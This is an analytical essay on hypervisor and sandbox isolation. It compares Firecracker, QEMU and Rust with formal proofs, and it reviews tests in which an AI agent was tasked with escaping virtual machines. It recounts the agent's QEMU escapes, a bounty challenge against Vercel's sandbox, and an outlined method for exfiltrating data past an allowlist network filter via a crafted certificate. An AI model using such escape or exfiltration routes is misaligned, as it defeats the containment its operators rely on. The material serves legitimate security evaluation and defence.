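Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested Firecracker against attacks on processor flaws in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023). They ran existing demonstration attacks between processes and between microVMs, with and without Amazon's recommended defences. Firecracker itself added little protection against Spectre or MDS, a related family of attacks that leak data from the processor's internal buffers. Nearly all the protection came from the host kernel and the processor's updates.

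In two particularly bad results for Firecracker, attacks worked despite Amazon's recommended defences. One was an MDS attack that worked against Firecracker's microVMs but not against ordinary processes. The other was a Spectre attack that worked even with simultaneous multithreading off, a standard precaution that stops two programs from running on one processor core at the same time. Demonstrations like these generally use a victim program that suits the attack, so the study shows that the barrier had gaps, but not how much an attacker could steal from a real customer.

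Since then, cloud companies have replaced some of the affected processors with models that block MDS in hardware, but researchers have found new attacks. In *VMScape* (2025), Graf, Rüegge and colleagues at ETH Zurich attacked the monitor process from a guest and read QEMU's memory at about 32 bytes a second on an AMD Zen 4 processor. Reading a gigabyte at that rate would take more than a year, but reading a 32-byte encryption key takes one second once the attacker has found it. Linux now clears the processor's record of past branches before it returns from a guest to the monitor. The attack relied on the processor's predictions rather than a memory error, so rewriting QEMU in Rust would not have removed the cause.

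Old processors are still a problem too. In *Rain* (2025), Hertogh, Quakkelaar and colleagues combined two flaws, public since 2018, to steal a web server's private key from another virtual machine on Google's cloud. On Amazon's cloud, they could read only less sensitive data from the host, because Amazon's additional defences keep guests' memory out of the host kernel's reach. Such defences limit what any leak can reveal, including leaks that nobody has discovered yet.

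The most reliable precaution is to avoid sharing hardware between customers. An operator can give each customer whole processor cores, which prevents many of these attacks, or a whole server, which prevents nearly all attacks between customers. Either choice reduces the number of customers per server, which Amazon built Firecracker to increase.

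## Attack tests with AI agents and bounty hunters

In August 2026, a researcher at the security company Trail of Bits asked an AI agent to break out of a QEMU virtual machine, and by the researcher's count it succeeded three times. The same agent failed to escape from Firecracker. That month, Vercel offered a public bounty for breaking out of the Firecracker microVMs in its live service. Such tests show whether an attacker can turn flaws into an escape, which vulnerability counts can't, but neither test was designed to isolate the effect of Rust.

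### Three attempts against QEMU

The agent used GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work. According to Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, the researcher told the agent it was in a contest and would win by leaving the virtual machine and reading a particular file on the host. The host was the researcher's own computer, running Debian 12, an older Linux release that still gets security updates.

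The agent could do anything inside the guest. It started on the host and logged in to the guest from there, because escape attempts were likely to crash the guest. Starting on the host made cheating possible, but the researcher could check the final exploit for it.

| Attempt | What the researcher had updated | Where the flaws were | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Nothing yet | KVM (Januscape) | The host froze after about an hour |
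| Second | The host kernel, to Debian's latest version | libslirp, a networking library that QEMU uses | Escape |
| Third | QEMU and libslirp, rebuilt from the latest source | QEMU, KVM and libslirp | Escape after about 12 hours |

The count of three QEMU escapes is generous, because in the first attempt the agent's exploit froze the host instead of reading the file. The researcher had no doubt that the exploit would have worked after some revision. That is plausible, since Kim says he has an exploit for the same flaw that runs code on the host. But the agent also froze the host in the Firecracker test, and Trail of Bits counted that as a failure to escape. By the same standard, the agent escaped from QEMU twice and never escaped from Firecracker.

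The third attempt is the most informative because the researcher had removed the easy routes, including every QEMU feature the virtual machine didn't need. The agent used four flaws. Three were previously unknown, and Debian had not adopted the fix for the fourth because nobody had recognised the flaw as a security problem. The agent gave up on several approaches, and the researcher mainly helped by restarting the computer when it froze.

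The agent also found four flaws that it didn't use, and ordinary precautions stopped it from using two of them. One was in the host's print server, where AppArmor, a Linux feature that restricts which files a program can open, blocked access to the files the agent needed. The other was a buffer overflow, a form of memory corruption, in QEMU's C graphics code. The agent couldn't reach it because the virtual machine had no display.

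A monitor in Rust would have removed only some of the four flaws the agent used. Two were in KVM, where no monitor can fix them. The one in QEMU was a logic bug, according to a reader's comment on *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (Schneier, 2026). The one in libslirp made the library copy data from beyond the end of a packet. Safe Rust would probably have prevented this, but only if the developers had rewritten libslirp as well as QEMU. Removing one flaw might have defeated this attempt, but the agent could then have looked for another.

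Firecracker has neither libslirp nor the QEMU feature with the logic bug, so it would have avoided both flaws even if its developers had written it in C.

### What one run against Firecracker can show

Trail of Bits called Firecracker "obviously a substantially harder target". That is probably right, given how little of it a guest can reach, but the test is weaker evidence for this than it seems.

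All the runs took place on one computer, whose owner had turned off the kernel's defences against processor flaws. The researcher set no fixed time budget, didn't report how long the Firecracker run lasted, and didn't repeat any run under the same conditions. After n runs without an escape, the highest escape rate still compatible with the results at the 95% confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For one run that is 95%, so the single failed attempt against Firecracker rules out only escape rates above 95%. Ten failures would lower the limit to 26%, and it would take 59 to reach 5%.

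Time matters just as much. If the agent needs 24 hours on average to escape from Firecracker and is equally likely to succeed in each hour it keeps trying, it would fail in 61% of 12-hour runs (e^(−12/24) ≈ 0.61). The researcher acknowledged that the agent might have escaped with more time.

The Firecracker breakout that iTnews reported is direct evidence that an escape route existed. It used PwnEscape, a flaw that had been in Linux for at least 16 years and so was almost certainly in the host kernel during the August test. The agent could have reached the flaw if the Firecracker guest had a network card. Its failure in August therefore shows only that it didn't find a way through in the time it had, not that Firecracker's host was secure.

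### How a fair comparison would work

Whiteley (2026), in *The AI escape is a red herring*, argues that the real problem is that people can't tell a good sandbox from a bad one. Andronchik and Lokhmakov likewise cite a 2026 survey of agent security that lists the measurement of sandboxes as an open challenge. For the question of what Rust contributes, the least that would do is a test of four monitors:

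| | Few devices | More devices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| C | kvmtool, a lightweight monitor | QEMU in its usual configuration |
| Rust | Firecracker | Cloud Hypervisor |

Comparing the rows would show the effect of language, and comparing the columns the effect of size. Neither comparison is perfect, because kvmtool has had less hardening than Firecracker, since its developers never meant it to confine hostile customers, and QEMU is much older than Cloud Hypervisor. QEMU's stripped-down microVM configuration could serve as a second small C monitor.

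The testers would have to keep everything else the same:

- Within each column, every guest gets the same devices, so that a C disk device faces a Rust disk device.
- All four monitors run on the same fully updated host kernel, with nested virtualization off, and under the same user rights and system-call filter.
- Each run has the same model, the same number of hours and the same spending limit, and starts without notes from earlier runs.
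- The agent starts inside the guest, where a real attacker would be, and knows only what a customer would know about the host.

Every test uses the same host kernel. If an agent can escape through the kernel, it has little reason to attack the monitor, and all four monitors will look equally weak. The main measure should therefore be whether the agent took control of the monitor process through a flaw in the monitor. Testers should also count the monitor flaws confirmed in each run, since there may be too few complete escapes to compare.

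Models' familiarity with the software could also bias the results. Their training data probably contains far more about QEMU's past flaws than about kvmtool's, and Yang and colleagues found that success on logic flaws roughly doubled when a model could recognise the software. Changing the names in the source code would reduce this advantage but not remove it.

Thirty runs for each monitor would be enough to tell an escape rate of 50% from one of 20%, but not 20% from 10%. At 12 hours each, the 120 runs would take 1,440 hours of machine time, or six days on ten computers. That is much less work than writing a new monitor, so it's a little surprising that nobody seems to have published such a test.

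### Vercel's bounty challenge

Vercel's challenge ran from 18 August to 1 September 2026. Vercel offered up to $50,000 per report, from a pool of $1 million, and reserved the highest payment for flaws that let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Its chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he looked forward to showing what frontier models can and can't exploit, according to The Stack's *vercel puts 1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*.

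Each Firecracker guest runs the customer's code in a container. Vercel assumes that this code is hostile and that it controls the guest's kernel, so escaping from the container into the guest earned no bounty. Researchers had to get past either the microVM itself or a filter on the host that checks the guest's outgoing connections against a list of approved destinations.

Vercel paid only for attacks that researchers could demonstrate on a live sandbox. Before the challenge, its chief technology officer had run a similar test with an open-weight model without safeguards. The model didn't escape, but it mapped the guest's kernel, built a virtual machine for testing and wrote a fuzzer.

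Yibelo writes in *PwnEscape* that Vercel's final tally included only one Critical finding, a flaw in the host kernel. Researchers therefore found no Critical flaw in Firecracker or the network filter. Yibelo's team also reported a way past the network restrictions, which must have received a lower rating. Firecracker may have lower-rated flaws too.

Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reports that Rauch first described the one Critical finding as a flaw in KVM, but the faulty code is in the host's networking. Yibelo had set out to see how far a guest could influence the host kernel without attacking KVM.

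This is a better result for Firecracker than the Trail of Bits run, because many people could take part and the target was a well-maintained production service. It's hard to say how much better. Yibelo's team found its flaw within three days by looking at the kernel, and other teams may also have preferred the kernel to a small monitor. That would count in Firecracker's favour, but it would also mean that fewer people tested the monitor.

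The rewards may also have kept some flaws from being counted. Google pays up to $250,000 for a full escape through KVM, five times Vercel's maximum, so a researcher with such an exploit had a reason to report it to Google instead. Because Vercel wanted a live demonstration, a memory error like the one Mythos Preview found in a monitor but couldn't exploit might have earned nothing, unless it could crash another customer's sandbox.

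### An exit through the network filter

Code in a guest can do harm without escaping. In October 2026, the security startup AIR announced that it had found a way for an agent to send data out of Vercel Sandbox past the network filter. Smalley (2026) outlines the method in *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*. The agent sends a specially made digital certificate to a server on the approved list. When that server processes the certificate, it contacts a second server, which the attacker controls, and passes on the data.

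The filter checks where the guest connects, and the guest connects only to an approved server. Firecracker and the host kernel also work correctly, and the agent stays inside its virtual machine. A formally verified monitor on a formally verified kernel would have made no difference unless the specification also covered what approved servers do with the data they receive.

AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman told Smalley that Vercel needed time to fix the flaw and wasn't yet sure how. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited it, but couldn't rule that out. The difficulty is understandable because the unwanted connection starts on a server that may belong to somebody else. An operator can approve fewer servers, but an agent that needs to download software or call other services must have access to at least one.

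It is easier to limit what the agent can steal. Every program in the guest can read a password or access key stored there, and a thief can keep using it long after the sandbox has stopped. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* instead describes having the filter on the host add the key to approved requests as they leave. The agent can use the key without seeing it, so AIR's method couldn't send it to an attacker. The method could still leak a customer's documents or source code if the agent had to read them for its work.

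### Whether ordinary virtual machines still contain such agents

Trail of Bits concluded that people can no longer assume a virtual machine alone will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. It recommended treating such agents as an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for skilled and patient attackers such as those who work for governments. The security writer Bruce Schneier linked to the test and wrote that using a virtual machine to contain such an agent "won't work".

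The counterargument is that these were fixable flaws in neglected software. InfoQ wrote in its headline that the escapes proved virtual machines and operating systems need better maintenance. According to the comment under Schneier's post, Paolo Bonzini, who helps maintain QEMU, said the feature with the logic bug was needed only for Windows XP and 2003 and "should be retired". He linked to a patch.

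This reply works well for the first two attempts. Developers had already fixed the flaws involved, so a host running their latest versions would have stopped those attacks. But the researcher was only partly to blame for the outdated software, since Debian's latest packages still contained the flaws used in the second attempt. A user who installs every available update would normally expect to be safe from flaws that developers have already fixed.

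It works less well for the third attempt. A newer kernel would have removed one of the four flaws, but the other three were unknown, so nobody could have installed fixes for them. Being able to fix every flaw once it is found helps little if attackers find flaws faster than developers can deliver fixes. The Januscape fix took about two weeks to reach stable Linux releases. In that time, one agent could make 28 consecutive runs as long as the third attempt, and an attacker with enough money could run many agents at once.

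Still, the test supports only the claim that a standard QEMU virtual machine on a desktop computer may not contain a model like GPT-5.6-Cyber for a day, which is narrower than "It won't work." Trail of Bits itself recommended a monitor with a small attack surface, such as Firecracker, along with faster updates, fewer privileges and active monitoring. Bonzini's wish to retire an old feature fits that advice, so the two sides disagree less about what operators should do than about whether it will be enough.

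Trail of Bits also suggested limiting how long an agent can run and giving it a fresh environment each time. This should help against an agent that turns hostile on its own during a task, because it would have to restart its research in every session. It would help less against a human attacker who uses AI. Firecracker and Linux are open source, so the attacker can spend weeks looking for a flaw on a private server and needs the real sandbox only for the final attack.

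## What Rust costs, and what partial or full proofs add

Rust gives weaker assurance against a patient attacker than a full proof does, so the case for using Rust without a full proof rests largely on cost. Rust is clearly cheaper than full proof for a new monitor. The saving is smaller for an existing monitor in C, because somebody has to rewrite it. AI systems are now making proofs cheaper, which also reduces the saving.

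### The cost of writing and rewriting code in Rust

The best productivity data come from Android. Vander Stoep compared Rust and C++ changes made by Google's developers. Rust changes needed about 20% fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25% less time in review. Developers rolled back (undid after merging) medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones.

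Many of the developers worked in both languages, so the difference isn't simply that better programmers chose Rust. But nobody assigned the languages at random, and the C++ changes may more often have been to old, tangled components where any change is risky. The figures also leave out the time developers spend writing a change before review, when a strict compiler would probably slow them down the most. Rust's advantage in review time grew noticeably between 2023 and 2024. Vander Stoep suspects this is because the team had become more experienced with Rust, so a team new to the language should expect worse results at first. Even with these reservations, the data make it hard to believe that Rust is much more expensive for new code.

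There is much less evidence about how much work it takes to replace C code that already works. *Asterinas* took three years and more than 50 contributors to reach about 100,000 lines of Rust, and still supports only part of what Linux does. A rewrite can also lose behaviour that the old program got right, as happened with the Rust versions of the Unix tools, so the work includes finding and fixing new logic flaws.

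Google avoids most of this work by leaving old code in place and replacing selected parts. Chromium now has Rust parsers for PNG images, JSON data and web fonts. Parsers are good candidates because they take hostile input and have a fairly narrow interface with the rest of the program. A monitor's virtual disk and network card are good candidates for the same reasons.

Rust's run-time checks probably slow a server very little, because they affect only the monitor's code, not the guest's. If the monitor used 5% of the server's processor time and the checks slowed the monitor by 10%, the server would lose 0.5% of its capacity.

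### What a proof can cover that a type system can't

Rust's compiler checks one fixed set of rules in every program, while a proof can cover any property that can be stated precisely, including who may learn which information. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* explains this with two simple machines, each with a public and a private register.

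Suppose machines A and B each have a public register containing 0, while the private register contains 0 in A and 1 in B. An observer who sees only the public registers can't tell the machines apart. Both then run a program that sets the public register to 1 if the private register contains 1. The public registers now differ, which reveals the private values to the observer. The Rust compiler would accept this program because every memory access is valid. An attempt to prove noninterference would fail, because it requires showing that two states that look the same to an observer still look the same after every step.

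For a hypervisor, the observer could be another guest. The property would then rule out the leak described earlier, in which a monitor reuses a buffer without clearing it. But the result covers only what the specification lets the observer see, so the program may still leak secrets through timing if the specification leaves out how long an operation takes.

The seL4 kernel is the usual reference for how much work a full proof takes. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, puts it at 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. That is 23 lines of proof and about half a working day per line of C. At the same rate, proving Firecracker, which had 50,000 lines in 2020, would have taken about 115 person-years. The true figure could be higher, because the parts of a large program depend on each other, or lower, because proof tools have improved since seL4.

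Biggs, Lee and Heiser studied critical Linux vulnerabilities and judged that a system built on a small kernel would have eliminated 29% of them without any proof. Verifying the kernel would have eliminated another 11 percentage points, for a total of 40%. These are rough expert judgements about operating systems, and the figures for a monitor could differ, but they suggest making a program small before proving it correct.

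### Bounded proofs in Firecracker

Amazon's Firecracker team chose something between ordinary testing and full proof. It uses Kani, an open-source tool that checks properties of Rust code for all inputs within a limit, a method called bounded model checking. A developer writes a harness, which looks like a test but leaves the inputs open. This one checks the faulty size comparison from the earlier section on Rust's rules:

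```rust
fn fits(start: u32, length: u32) -> bool {
    start + length <= 256
}

#[kani::proof]
fn check_fits() {
    let start: u32 = kani::any();    // any 32-bit number
    let length: u32 = kani::any();
    fits(start, length);
}
```

Kani translates the program into a logical formula that is true only for pairs of numbers that make a check fail. A solver then searches for such a pair. Here it would find one, such as 4,294,967,290 and 10, because Kani treats integer overflow as an error by default. If no such pair existed, Kani would prove that the checks pass for all 2^64 combinations. Testing those one at a time, at a billion per second, would take almost 600 years.

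Loops are the main difficulty. Kani writes out the body of a loop a fixed number of times and reports if the loop could run more times than that. In *Kani*, Delmas, Hassan and colleagues (2026) describe a function in Firecracker's rate limiter that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Its loop runs at most 93 times for 64-bit numbers, but the resulting formula was so large that the solver hadn't finished after an hour.

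They solved this by adding an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop. Kani then had to check only that the invariant holds at the start and that one pass preserves it, and the proof took about half a second. The solver couldn't handle the natural specification, though, so they proved only that the result is greater than zero, which would also be true of a function that always returned 1.

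The project's own post, Kani (2023), describes seven months of work by one engineer from the Kani team and one from Firecracker, or at most 14 person-months. The work produced 27 harnesses, which ran in about 15 minutes on every code change. There were 34 by the time of the 2026 paper.

One group of harnesses covers the rate limiter, which stops a guest from using more than its share of the disk or network. The limiter gives each guest tokens at a fixed rate, and the guest uses one token per byte. If the limiter issues two tokens every 3 nanoseconds, each token takes 1.5 nanoseconds. After 11 nanoseconds the guest receives 7 tokens, which should use up 10.5 nanoseconds. The old code rounded this down to 10, so half a nanosecond was counted again toward the next token. In some cases, this let a guest exceed its limit by up to 0.01%.

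The developers had written a proof by hand that the limiter's clock couldn't drift in this way, but the proof had its own rounding error. It treated −⌊−x⌋ as equal to ⌊x⌋, although for x = 10.5 the first is 11 and the second is 10. When they added the property as a check, Kani rejected the code. People can miss mistakes in an informal proof that machine checking would usually catch.

Another group of harnesses covers the virtio queue. One fills guest memory with arbitrary bytes and checks that Firecracker notifies the guest whenever one section of the virtio standard requires it. Others check that the code doesn't panic. An earlier post, Kani (2022), describes a proof about how the virtual disk parses requests from a hostile guest.

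AWS's *How Open Source Projects are Using Kani to Write Better Software* lists five bugs that Kani found in Firecracker's rate limiter and one in its virtio code. The virtio bug let a guest crash Firecracker by placing part of a queue at addresses reserved for devices. None of the six allowed an escape, but developers had missed them despite testing. In another Amazon project, Kani took 20 seconds to find a bug that more than 16 million fuzzing runs had missed.

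### Why the proofs didn't catch CVE-2026-5747

These proofs didn't prevent Firecracker's out-of-bounds write, even though it was in virtio code. The simplest explanation is that the harnesses described in 2023 couldn't cover the PCI transport, which Firecracker added only in 2025. Delmas and colleagues describe no proof about that transport either, and the harnesses that ran on every change evidently didn't stop the flaw from reaching a release.

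The 2023 queue proof probably wouldn't have revealed the flaw even if the transport had existed then. Its harness sets the queue to a fixed size of 256, marks it as ready, and assumes that its layout in guest memory is valid. The flaw let a guest change the queue's settings after activation, so the guest could make the proof's assumptions false. Functions that used the queue checked the layout, but with debug assertions, which Rust normally leaves out of release builds.

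The harness also doesn't cover a guest that changes a value between two reads by the monitor, because it fixes the contents of guest memory once, before the function starts. Delmas and colleagues note that Kani doesn't yet check Rust's aliasing rules for unsafe code.

A suitable property would have been short: a guest can change a queue's settings only during the stage for configuring queues, as Firecracker 1.14.4 now enforces. If q is the settings before a write by the guest and q′ is the settings afterwards, the rule is:

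write outside that stage → q′ = q

The transport has only a few stages and registers, so it is well suited to bounded model checking. The developers could have taken the rule from their older transport, which already enforced it, but they would have had to remember that the new code needed its own harness.

### Hypervisors with full proofs

Amazon went much further with the Nitro Isolation Engine, a component of the hypervisor on its Graviton5 cloud servers. The older hypervisor enforced isolation but also contained device drivers and business logic, which made a proof much harder. Amazon's engineers therefore moved the isolation code into a small new component written in Rust. The rest of the hypervisor must now send this component a request for any operation on a guest's memory or processor state, and the component checks each request before carrying it out.

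The Nitro Isolation Engine's developers proved that its verified operations are memory-safe, free of runtime errors and faithful to a detailed specification, and that they preserve the confidentiality and integrity of guests' data. To make this feasible, they wrote the engine in a restricted form of Rust without traits, which the RustBelt model also omitted. They proved the engine's locks correct separately, according to Mulligan (2025) in *Nitro Isolation Engine*.

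The proof doesn't yet cover the whole engine. Chong, Dockins and colleagues list the operations that create and manage virtual machines, guest power management and some error handling as complete, with PCI device management and the virtual interrupt controller still to come. The second gap matters because the ITScape flaw was in KVM's interrupt controller for Arm processors, and Graviton5 is an Arm processor. There is no sign of a similar flaw in Amazon's engine, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

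The proof's assumptions also include a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware, according to Saidi's *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017) describes a seL4 proof that reaches the machine code, so it doesn't depend on a correct compiler. This difference probably matters little for engineers who use a restricted form of Rust and aren't trying to trick the compiler, despite the faults Claude found in Rust's compiler. The hardware assumption is more serious, because attacks such as Spectre exploit the processor's actual behaviour.

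Verification doesn't require Rust. Columbia Engineering (2021) announced SeKVM, a version of KVM with a machine-checked proof of security, and KVM is written in C. But Saidi says Rust's ownership rules make some parts of verification easier, so a team's work in Rust remains useful if it later decides to prove more.

Published figures suggest how much proof different methods need:

| Project or tool | Program | Proof text | Lines of proof per line of program |
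| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kani on Hifitime, a Rust time library | About 9,500 lines | 1,674 lines of harnesses | About 0.2 |
| Verus, a tool for full proofs about Rust | Various | Various | About 5 |
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C | 200,000 lines | 23 |
| Nitro Isolation Engine | Size not announced | 330,000 lines, including the model | Unknown |

The figures for Hifitime and Verus come from Delmas and colleagues. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because Hifitime's harnesses cover selected properties, while the seL4 proof covers the kernel's full specified behaviour. The Nitro total was about 260,000 lines in December 2025, so the proof has kept growing with its coverage.

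Verus lies between Kani and the method used for seL4. The programmer writes specifications and hints in the Rust source, and a solver fills in much of the proof. Chen, Li and colleagues used it for Atmosphere, a small kernel written in Rust. At five lines of proof per line of code, the 2020 version of Firecracker would need 250,000 lines of proof, compared with more than a million at seL4's ratio.

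### AI-written proofs

Kleppmann argues that writing proofs is one of the best uses for a language model, because a small, reliable proof checker verifies every step. If the model makes something up, the checker rejects it and the model tries again. A person doesn't need to read the proof to know that it is valid.

In October 2026, Anthropic reported in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had produced machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries, in a project with the company Theorem. Claude sometimes had to fix a bug before the property was true. For one library, written for RISC-V processors, the result rules out memory-error crashes in test programs that use it, provided the programs are single-threaded and the input is below a size limit.

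This is a large number of libraries, but the example falls far short of proving a library correct. It covers memory errors, which safe Rust already prevents from corrupting anything, and leaves out logic flaws. The single-thread condition would also be a serious limit for a monitor, whose guest can change shared memory at any moment. Researchers are working on the harder case of concurrent programs, and *VerusWeave* (2026) is a benchmark for AI systems that repair proofs about such programs in Rust.

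AI-written proofs have also reached code closer to a hypervisor. *KVerus* (2026) generates proofs for Rust code, and Asterinas's developers have accepted some of them into CortenMM, the kernel's memory-management system. Memory-management flaws caused several of the KVM escapes of 2026, so a proof is more useful there than in most of a monitor's code. Microsoft's *Verifying Rust cryptography in SymCrypt, from standards to code* reports that AI agents at the company help prove that new cryptographic code in Rust matches published standards.

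Theorem Labs reports a 350-fold speed-up over manual verification for *lf-lean*, a project that translated material from one proof language into another. The same speed-up would reduce the 115 person-years estimated above to about four person-months. But the original material largely determines what the translation must contain, and nobody has written an equally complete description of what a monitor should do.

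Anthropic reports that Claude completed a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that uses 29,511 smaller theorems, so the length of a proof is no longer much of an obstacle. But that theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, while a monitor's specification has to define which files belong to a guest, what happens when a device resets halfway through a request, and much else that its developers may never have written down.

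Delmas and colleagues had an AI assistant write both specifications and proofs for Hifitime. The work uncovered six bugs, including one that an existing test had recorded as correct behaviour. Kani can show that the code meets a specification, but not that the specification is strong enough, as the divisor function that could always return 1 illustrates. So although Delmas and colleagues say nobody needs to trust the assistant's specifications, because Kani checks each one against the code, a person still has to review them. For isolation, that review may become most of the work.

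### When it is worth going beyond Rust

When each line of a program took half a day to prove, relying on a safe language alone made sense for almost every monitor. Quicker proofs change this most for small pieces of code where a mistake can lead directly to an escape. Obvious candidates are the unsafe code that handles guest memory, the records that match disk requests with their buffers, and the rules for setting up a device. A proof of the setup rules could have prevented CVE-2026-5747 with a tiny fraction of the effort needed to verify all of Firecracker.

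Proving the entire monitor is still harder to justify while it runs on an unverified Linux kernel. Even a perfect monitor wouldn't have stopped PwnEscape. A team with a large budget for proofs would probably do better to spend much of it on the hypervisor, as Amazon did.

Reducing the work a proof takes also weakens the case for rewriting old C code in Rust. If an AI system could prove that QEMU's virtual disk is memory-safe for every input, a Rust version would add little to that device's memory safety. The proofs published so far are too limited to replace a rewrite, and they would need updating whenever the device changed.

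Rust has a lasting advantage over proofs because its compiler checks new code automatically. When Firecracker's developers added the PCI transport, the compiler checked all the safe Rust in it from the first build, whereas a proof about the transport would have existed only if somebody had written one. Developers can reduce this gap by requiring a proof harness for a new device's setup rules before merging it, which is no longer unreasonable now that AI can write most of the proof.
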